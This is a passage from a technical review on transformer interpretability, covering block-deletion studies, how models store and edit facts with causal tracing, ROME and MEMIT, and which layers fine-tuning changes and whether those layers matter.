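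These blocks may be needed for calculation more than for reasoning. In one problem, Qwen had to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages a minute. Without block 23, it set up the division correctly but answered 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing the same block also greatly increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in Qwen's code, while its summaries of news articles stayed about as good as before. The block may do some kind of exact symbol handling that both calculation and coding require, but the experiments don't identify the computation.

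The depth of the critical blocks also varies. Llama's are near the middle and Qwen's is about four fifths of the way up. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) applied the same skipping test and found that reasoning about images depended mostly on late layers.

As in the toy model with three blocks, a behaviour can depend on a block whether or not fine-tuning changed that block's weights. We therefore can't infer that later training left the critical blocks unchanged or made its improvements elsewhere.

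### Compensation and interaction

A small drop in performance after a deletion may mean only that other parts of the model made up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another would often compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't the only cause. They also found late MLPs that lower the score of the current most likely token. Removing an earlier part that supports this token also makes these MLPs lower its score less, as in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments.

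The compensation can be spread across many neurons. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how the neurons in the final MLP responded when an attention head was missing. In one model, the 1,000 neurons that responded most accounted for only about half of the total change. Normalisation could also contribute, because removing one component's output can shorten the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. But in the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, this explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

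Because blocks affect one another, the damage from removing two of them is generally not the sum of the damage from removing each. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, give a small example, measured as perplexity on text from books:

| Blocks removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.985 |
| 10 | 14.992 |
| 11 | 15.015 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.454 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.428 |

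Blocks 27 and 10 are the least important individually, but removing 10 and 11 together does less harm than removing 27 and 10. If the effects added up, removing 10 and 11 would give a perplexity 0.031 higher, but the measured perplexity is 0.026 lower. Testing the blocks again after each deletion doesn't find the better pair, because that procedure removes block 27 first. The differences are tiny, so this example shows only that the best pair need not consist of the two best single choices. Ding and colleagues also found that the ranking of the middle blocks shifted considerably as they removed others, while the ranking of early and late blocks was steadier.

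They treat the blocks as players in a cooperative game. If $u(S)$ is the model's performance when it keeps only the blocks in set $S$, then block $i$ contributes

$$\Delta_i(S) = u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S).$$

A block's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average of this difference over every possible order of adding the blocks. The blocks of a 32-block model can form about 4.3 billion sets, so Ding and colleagues tested a sample of them, trained a small network to predict the performance of the rest, and estimated the averages from its predictions.

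This method worked much better than ShortGPT's Block Influence for removing many blocks. With nine blocks removed from Llama 3 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 45 with this method and 2,550 with Block Influence. SLEB, a simpler method that removes one block at a time and retests the rest after each removal, reached 64. Most of the gain therefore came from taking earlier removals into account, which SLEB also does.

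A Shapley value is an average, so it does not show how blocks interact. Two blocks each have a value of one half whether either one is enough for a behaviour or the behaviour needs both. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to look at the results for each combination of blocks.

The values also depend on the measure of performance, which in this case was perplexity. The blocks that mattered most for predicting text were not the ones that mattered most for answering exam questions. With nine blocks removed from Llama 2 7B, Ding and colleagues' method gave a perplexity of 25 on Wikipedia text, compared with 82 for ShortGPT. But on the exam questions in MMLU, where guessing scores 25% and the intact model scored 42%, their model scored 27% and ShortGPT's scored 38%.

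## Where recalled facts are stored

Much of the research on where models store what they learn concerns single facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. According to the best-known account, models store these facts in MLPs somewhat before the middle of the stack. This account gained support from methods that change a fact by editing the weights of those MLPs. The edits often work, but their success turned out to be weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

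### MLPs as key-value memories

The account builds on Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In older models, an MLP has two matrices with a simple function $f$ between them, and its output is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, f(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i .$$

Here the key $k_i$ is row $i$ of the first matrix, and it determines which inputs activate the neuron. The value $v_i$ is column $i$ of the second matrix, and it is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention. In Llama-style MLPs, a row of the gate matrix and a row of the up matrix together determine how strongly the neuron responds.

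Suppose the stream has one coordinate for "space" and one for "needle", and $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. Neuron 1 has the key $(1, 1)$, subtracts 1 before applying $f$, and writes 2 units of "Seattle". Neuron 2 has the key $(-1, 1)$ and writes 2 units of "thread".

| Text so far | Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | The MLP adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Space" | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| "sewing needle" | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 "thread" |
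| "Space Needle" | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 "Seattle" |
| "Needle", with a weak trace of "Space" | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 "Seattle", 1 "thread" |

The MLP can recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle only at the last token of the name, after attention has brought over the information that the previous word was "Space".

Geva and colleagues examined 160 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students found at least one pattern in every set. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. When Geva and colleagues applied the output layer to each value, the top token matched the word that followed the text that activated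 the key most in at most about 3.5% of cases, which is still far above chance, and almost never in the first ten layers.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction didn't match the top prediction of any of its neurons. So even if an MLP works as a memory, it doesn't usually store each fact in its own neuron.

Dai and colleagues nevertheless looked for "knowledge neurons" in BERT in 2021. They used gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to a fact, then edited the corresponding weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this method on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The edits were meant to make the model prefer a false answer to the true one. It did so for 28.7% of the facts after editing, up from 22.2% before. Their own editing method follows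 older work on matrices as associative memories. It treats the whole vector of neuron activations as the key, and the second matrix as a map from keys to values.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for the depth and position at which a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every internal vector.
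2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but replaces one internal vector with its clean copy, then lets the rest of the model run normally.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring it in late layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there.

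Restoring MLP contributions at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. This kind of tracing usually restores five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so it can identify a region of the stack but not a single block.

A second experiment tested whether recall needs the MLPs. Meng and colleagues again restored the stream at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Recall must therefore depend on the MLPs in between. Fixing attention instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

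Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs read the subject's name and add the subject's properties to the stream, and that attention in later layers copies these properties to the end of the prompt. In the example, this recall can begin before the model has processed the words indicating that the answer should be a location. Layer 15 of 48 is less than a third of the way up, so "middle" is a loose description.

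### Editing a fact with ROME and MEMIT

If an MLP's second matrix $W$ maps a subject's key $k_*$ to its properties, changing $W$ should change the fact. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

To find $k_*$, ROME averages the neuron activations at the subject's last token over several short texts. It finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the MLP writes it. The matrix $C$ records which activations are common in ordinary text, so that the edit interferes less with them. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

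$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*},$$

so the edit affects other subjects to the extent that their keys resemble the edited one.

In the two-neuron MLP, the key for "Space Needle" is the pair of neuron activations $(1, 0)$. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and the edit should make the MLP write 2 units of "Paris" instead of 2 units of "Seattle". ROME then changes only the column for neuron 1, and "sewing needle" still produces "thread". But the ambiguous input in the last row of the table has the key $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the edit unintentionally changes its output to 1 unit of "Paris" and 1 unit of "thread".

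Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts for testing edits. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one for practically every fact, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. The model's accuracy on similar subjects that should have kept their original answers fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Fine-tuning one layer was just as successful on the edited prompts, but lowered accuracy on similar subjects to 40.4%. When they varied the location of the edit, edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18. They took this agreement with the tracing results as confirmation that the MLPs there store facts.

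ROME inserts one fact at a time. For larger numbers, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT, which edits several neighbouring MLPs. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the change to the stream after layer 8 that would produce each new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of this change, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues up to layer 8. In each layer, the update is

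$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new facts' keys, the columns of $R$ are the changes the layer should make, and $C_0$ represents the existing memories. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT balances errors on new and old associations.

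After MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the right answer for 96.7% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME inserted the same facts one after another, the model gave the right answer for only 21.0% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues asked whether the match between tracing and editing holds for individual facts. If it does, an edit in layer 5 should work better for a fact that tracing places in layer 5 than for one it places in layer 17. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest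 possible increase.

The strength of the tracing effect did not predict editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that MEMIT edits, some of them in layers 16 to 20.

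ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, which partly explains these figures. It can't be the whole explanation, because the results were similar for rephrased prompts, effects on neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The clearest relationship appeared when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost what tracing measures. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

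One proposed explanation for why edits can work outside the blocks that tracing identifies is that they override the fact stored there. Suppose blocks 5 to 9 together write 4 units of "Seattle" at the end of the subject's name, and an edit makes block 12 write 10 units of "Paris" at the same position. If attention later copies both to the end of the prompt and each unit adds 1 to the token's logit, "Paris" leads by 6 and is about 400 times as likely as "Seattle". The edit succeeds even though blocks 5 to 9 still write "Seattle". Tracing is meant to find where the model normally gets its answer, but an edit only needs a place from which a new signal can reach the output.

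Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related mechanism. Changing activations along a chosen direction can alter the output by activating a dormant pathway that plays no part in the model's normal computation. They connect this to rank-one edits and argue that it explains the mismatch Hase and colleagues found. Wang and Veitch found a similar mismatch when randomly chosen attention heads could often learn truthful answers as well as the heads a probe had selected.

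One reply is that Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact, so an edit should work in a layer that didn't originally hold it. But then a successful edit can't confirm where the fact was originally stored. Hase and colleagues still defend tracing as a way to find where the stream carries information. Tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject as important, and that token is also the best position for an edit. Hase and colleagues conclude only that tracing doesn't show which layer to edit.

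Later results on the choice of layer mostly support them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried edits at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. One fixed layer per model and dataset usually worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer separately for each fact. On WikiBio, where the fixed layer did worst, it still did much better than the layer that tracing had selected:

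| Share of the edit reproduced | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| One fixed layer | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer selected by tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

A good place to edit therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the individual fact. Tracing may still help edits generalise. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits to layers of a Gemma 3 model selected by tracing with edits to its last three layers. Both succeeded about equally often (95.2% and 94.8%), but edits to the traced layers scored higher on a finer test of generalisation (75.0 compared with 70.9).

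### What an edit changes inside the model

An override should look different inside the model from ordinary recall. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting edits and uses it on a few examples in GPT-2 XL. When the unedited model completed "Elon Musk was born in", the logit lens first showed a token related to South Africa in layer 39. After a ROME edit in layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" became the top token in layer 24, 15 layers earlier. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

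They also found that tracing placed the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt was worded. For the Eiffel Tower's location, it identified layer 16, 12 or 20. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the layer tracing identifies depends on the wording as well as the fact.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested on a larger scale whether the original fact survives editing. They trained a single mask on many different edits. The mask sets a small share of the weights in an edited matrix to zero so that the model prefers the original answer again. They then applied it to edits of facts not used in training. When the edits were made with ROME, the original answer became more likely than the new one for 82% of these facts in GPT-2 XL, 79% in Llama 3.2 3B and 68% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The masks removed 10% to 15% of the edited layer's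 weights.

The mask had never been trained on those facts, so the original information must still have been in the model. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was about 35 times its usual size, and later attention layers then passed on much more of it. The later MLPs behaved much as they did for the original fact. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. This would also explain why an edit often fails to carry over to related facts. A ROME edit doesn't even carry over to the same association in reverse, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer about landmarks in Seattle.

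Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new answer to a factual question without removing the old one. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), some fine-tuned models gave the new answer when asked the question but accepted both answers as correct when asked to check them.

### Side effects of editing

The formula for ROME shows why editing one fact can affect others, and these effects accumulate over repeated edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), GPT-J gradually lost earlier edits and other facts as ROME or MEMIT edited one fact after another, and ROME eventually caused a sudden collapse. GPT-J lost about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

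A single edit can ruin a model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity rose fiftyfold. Earlier work had traced such collapses to the denominator in the ROME update, which becomes abnormal when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. R-ROME, a corrected version, avoids the problem by using averaged keys consistently. This kind of collapse therefore comes from a fault in the implementation and isn't evidence about how models store facts.

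Newer editing methods can still seriously damage a model. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two newer methods, AnyEdit and RECT, reduced Qwen 2.5 7B to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits. *ManiEdit* proposes a competing method, which preserved accuracy over 500 edits, so its tests may not show the others at their best. In tests on medical facts, *MedKIT* (2026) found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit altered related facts and harmed general abilities, while methods that add separate memory modules left related facts largely unchanged. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a separate memory indexed by short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, its model retained over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

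Editing a model's stored facts can cause damage that standard tests don't detect. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, gave models passages that contradicted learned facts nobody had edited, and measured how strongly the models favoured their original answer over the one in the passage. After 1,000 edits with LoRA, Qwen 2.5 7B had the same MMLU score as before, but the strength of this preference varied 36% less from fact to fact, so the model distinguished less between passages it should believe and passages it should reject. Its error rate on the quarter of decisions where it was most confident rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

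These side effects fit the idea that many facts share the same weights, but they don't establish it. An edit that overrides a fact with an unusually strong signal could disturb later blocks even if each fact had its own weights.

### The MLP account in newer models

In newer models, there is better evidence for the region that Meng and colleagues identified than for the claim that a particular MLP there stores a given fact. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced knowledge of general rules in GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models. The strongest effects were again at the subject's last token, but their depth varied with the form of the knowledge. In GPT-J, the effects for formulas and descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for specific instances peaked in layers 13 to 15.

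*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found an early site dominated by MLPs in all four models it traced, including diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The account therefore isn't limited to models that write from left to right.

Attention may matter more in some model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the largest effects, as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had larger effects than the MLPs. But in a second test, which kept this attention in its corrupted state, the effect of restoring the residual stream barely fell. They argue that this test did not suppress attention enough. A third test, which set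 the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, again suggested that attention contributed more than the MLPs.

Early attention has to combine the tokens of a name, so blocking it would disrupt recall even if a later MLP held the fact. Disrupted recall therefore doesn't show that the attention weights in Qwen store facts. The study of diffusion models also traced a Qwen model and found an early contribution from attention, but the MLPs remained the main site.

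The clearest challenge to the idea that a fact is stored in a single place comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. They froze the subject's vectors at some depth, so that later blocks could read them but not change them, and looked for the earliest depth at which the model still gave the right answer. The average was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which is early in the stack rather than in the middle. This fits Gromov and colleagues' finding that models can lose many deep blocks and still answer exam questions.

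They then looked for a minimal set of blocks that had to process the subject. For the blocks outside the set, they substituted vectors from a different subject, such as Bill Gates for Angela Merkel. On average, the set contained about five blocks in Llama and seven in Qwen. In Llama, 33% of the sets skipped at least one block between their first and last, as did 79% in Qwen. For about 80% of the facts, a different set also worked, usually one that extended much deeper into the model.

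Hochman and colleagues conclude that models distribute facts over several layers and that the common picture of facts in specific MLPs is misleading. Their experiment shows that recall needs several blocks, but some of these may only prepare the subject's vector or convert the result into a usable form. The experiment also tests whole blocks, so it can't separate the role of MLPs from that of attention. It is unclear whether the model uses the alternative sets when nobody intervenes. Still, the results make it unlikely that a typical fact depends on one MLP alone. They also offer another reason why editing and tracing disagree: an edit may succeed at any stage the subject's vector has to pass through, even if that stage doesn't supply the fact.

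Further training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in three model families before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and replies). The overall profile across layers stayed similar, but in Qwen3 the largest effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14. Tracing may therefore pick out different layers in a base model and its fine-tuned version, even when both recall the same facts.

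## Which blocks fine-tuning changes, and whether those blocks matter

A base model and its fine-tuned version usually differ most in the blocks near the output, which is a common reason for fine-tuning only the late blocks. But the blocks that change most are often not the ones the new behaviour depends on.

### Change in the weights

The most direct measure of change is the distance between a block's old and new weights. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compute it for block $l$ as

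$$\Delta_l = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \Theta_l} \lVert W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2}.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The set $\Theta_l$ contains only the block's four attention matrices, so this version of the measure would miss any changes training made to the MLPs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention matrices hold 19% of a block's weights.

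The distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning would not show what the change does, even if it included every matrix. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B. The base model solves 59.5% of GSM8K's maths problems, and the released instruct version solves 64.5%. When Altaf gave the base model a random update of the same size as the real one in each attention and MLP matrix, the model solved only 4% to 6%.

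A large update doesn't even show that the model learned anything. Altaf trained one copy of a small Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies, and a second copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half. On new pairs, the first copy preferred the better reply 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is about chance. Yet the two updates were the same size.

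Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, proposes measuring the effect of an update relative to its size:

$$\text{leverage}(\delta) = \frac{\delta^{\top} F\, \delta}{\mathbb{E}_r\left[r^{\top} F\, r\right]}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the update, $r$ is a random update of the same size, and the Fisher matrix $F$ estimates how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities. In several released model families, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example replies, had about 5 times the leverage of a random update, while DPO had between 400 and 23,000 times that of a random update. Altaf found that in OLMo 2 1B the SFT update was 9.8% as large as the weights and the DPO update was less than 0.5%, so ranking updates by size would badly understate DPO's effect.

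### Change in the activations

The other approach is to run both versions on the same prompts and compare their residual streams. For each prompt $i$, Zhao and colleagues average the stream after a block over all tokens, which gives $\bar h_i$ for the base model and $\bar h'_i$ for the fine-tuned one. The simplest comparison is the average cosine over $N$ prompts:

$$\cos_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\bar h_i \cdot \bar h'_i}{\lVert \bar h_i\rVert\,\lVert \bar h'_i\rVert}.$$

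Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two versions arrange the prompts relative to one another. For each version, the researcher subtracts the average vector over all prompts, then fills a table with the dot products between every pair of prompts. With $K$ for the base model's table and $K'$ for the fine-tuned model's,

$$\mathrm{CKA}_l = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}'^{\,2}}}.$$

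Suppose the base model represents four prompts as $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The two measures respond very differently to some changes:

| What fine-tuning does to the vectors | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each one | 1 | 1 |
| Rotates each one by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Adds (10, 10) to each one | 0.04 | 1 |
| Exchanges the second and third | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third row matters most for trained styles. If fine-tuning makes a model add the same "answer like a pirate" vector to the stream on every prompt, CKA stays at 1 even though every reply changes. Both measures also describe the whole stream, so a change in block 3's output can lower the similarity after block 30.

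For attention, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that a head gives to position $j$ when it computes its output at position $i$, the change at position $i$ is

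$$D_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{\text{base}}_{ij}\,\log\frac{A^{\text{base}}_{ij}}{A^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}}.$$

Averaging $D_i$ over the positions in each prompt, and then over the prompts, gives the change for the whole head. If a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens before fine-tuning and 90 to 10 afterwards, the divergence at that position is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). But if the two tokens have the same value vector, the head's output hasn't changed. The measure also leaves out changes to the value vectors and to the MLPs.

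Where two models appear to differ most can depend on how the difference is measured. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared individual channels within the blocks of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart, ranking them by how much their activations differed and, separately, by how much their weights differed. Only 3.8% to 5.6% of the channels in the top 1% of one ranking were also in the top 1% of the other, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

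### Where models change most

Zhao and colleagues compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose these families because most other released chat models have also had preference training, which would make the effects of SFT hard to isolate. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two versions' average vectors was below 1 in most layers and exceeded 12 at the end. Some of that jump may occur because vectors in the residual stream get longer in later layers, and the same relative difference between longer vectors is a larger distance.

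They also fine-tuned the models themselves and tracked how much the attention weights changed. In OLMo 2 13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and just over 0.10 in the last one. The late blocks changed about twice as much as the early ones, but the early ones changed too. Layers whose weights changed more also had less similar activations (a correlation of −0.79), but any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate.

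The 1B comparison may not be valid. Altaf found that the weights of the released OLMo 2 1B SFT model have a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its base model and 0.995 with a different published checkpoint, so training can't have started from the main release. If Zhao and colleagues used the main release, their 1B results compare two unrelated models.

Even so, change very commonly increases towards the output. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) compared activations before and after 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, including some that are not transformers. Change increased towards the output in 189 of the 190 runs that used ordinary training methods. One of those methods gave earlier layers lower learning rates, which builds in some of the increase, but the pattern also appeared with a uniform rate. The increase is much sharper in some architectures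 than in others. The last layer accounted for about 41% of the total change in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2 medium.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back through the earlier blocks. Residual connections should limit this weakening, because they carry the signal directly to every block. Billa tested the idea by rescaling each training step so that every layer's weights changed by the same proportion. If late layers changed more only because they received larger updates, the difference should have disappeared.

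Larger updates near the output seem to explain the pattern in some models but not in others. For ordinary next-token training, Billa fitted a line to the change at seven depths. When the updates were equal, the line's slope rose from 0.51 to 0.61 in GPT-2 medium and fell from 0.13 to zero in Pythia 160M. In Pythia 1.4B the slope with equal updates was 0.27, so the small model's result doesn't hold for the whole Pythia family. None of these runs used instruction tuning, so they don't settle the question for chat models.

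### Swapping groups of blocks and training them separately

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the late blocks matter most for what SFT teaches. They replaced a group of blocks in the base model with the same blocks from the SFT model, and vice versa. They report that performance fell when they swapped early or late blocks and sometimes rose slightly when they swapped middle ones.

The swaps had tiny effects. In OLMo 2 13B, swapping the first fifth of the blocks lowered the score on MMLU exam questions by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle blocks raised it by 0.003. The largest of these changes amounts to three answers in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues give no error bars for the swaps, though they report that the trend was consistent across models and datasets. They attribute the small effects to how similar the two versions are. If they are right, MMLU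 is a poor test for this purpose, because a swap can only locate a behaviour on which the two versions clearly differ.

Their second experiment has larger effects. They divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal groups of blocks, applied LoRA to some of the groups and measured performance on GSM8K:

| Model | Blocks with LoRA | Score | Score with LoRA on all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Last fifth | 0.135 | 0.19 |
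| 7B | Second fifth | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| 13B | Second to fourth fifths | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 13B | First fifth | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 32B | Second and third fifths | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 32B | First fifth | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The paper concludes that the middle blocks are the best place to train, and calls the method Mid-Block Efficient Tuning. The 7B result is the most striking, but the location of its trained blocks is less clear than the name implies. The paper writes this setting as 01000 and calls it "upper-middle", but it also calls 10000 the bottom and 00001 the top, so 01000 must be the second fifth from the input, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4. Each of the three larger models has a different best setting.

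Chance could also explain some of the gains. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if the models attempted all of them, the difference between two scores near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.018 from the choice of problems alone. The 7B model's gain of 0.095 is more than five standard errors, but the 13B and 32B models' gains of 0.03 are less than two. Choosing the best of several settings inflates the gains further, and the paper reports no repeated training runs for this experiment. Oddly, the 32B model also scores barely higher than the 7B model when LoRA covers all the blocks, which suggests that something about the training or scoring lowered the larger models' scores.

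Zhao and colleagues' results on OLMo 2 13B are better evidence against training only the last blocks than for training any particular blocks in the middle. They trained one tenth of the blocks at a time and tested the model on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.48 for each of the first seven tenths, peaking at the fifth, and then fell to 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38 for the last three. They recommend training blocks at relative depths of 0.2 to 0.8, but the eighth tenth, which is inside that range, did worse than the first two, which are outside it.

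Together with the same researchers' measurements of change, this means the blocks that changed most in ordinary fine-tuning were the least useful to train alone. But what a group of blocks can learn alone may differ from what it contributes when all the blocks train together, as the toy model with three blocks showed.

### Edge attribution patching

Li and colleagues more directly compared what fine-tuning changes in a model with what matters to its performance. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on each of six datasets. Two datasets involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, two involved answering questions about a passage, and two involved translating English sentences into French. They then estimated which internal connections each fine-tuned model's performance depended on.

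A connection, or edge, runs from one component $u$, such as an attention head or MLP, to a later component $v$. The input to $v$ is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Patching the edge replaces only $u$'s term in that sum with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. The rest of the model still receives $u$'s normal output. If the right answer then loses much of its lead over the wrong one, the edge is important.

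Patching every edge in turn would take a very large number of runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\nabla_{a_v} L(x)\cdot\big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big)\right]\right|.$$

Here $L$ is the lead of the right answer, $a_v(x)$ is the normal input to $v$, and $a_v(x')$ is that input with $u$'s term taken from the corrupted prompt. The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats $L$ as linear near the normal input. For example, if $L$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of a "negative review" feature in $v$'s input, and $u$ supplies 4 units that disappear when the prompt is corrupted, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

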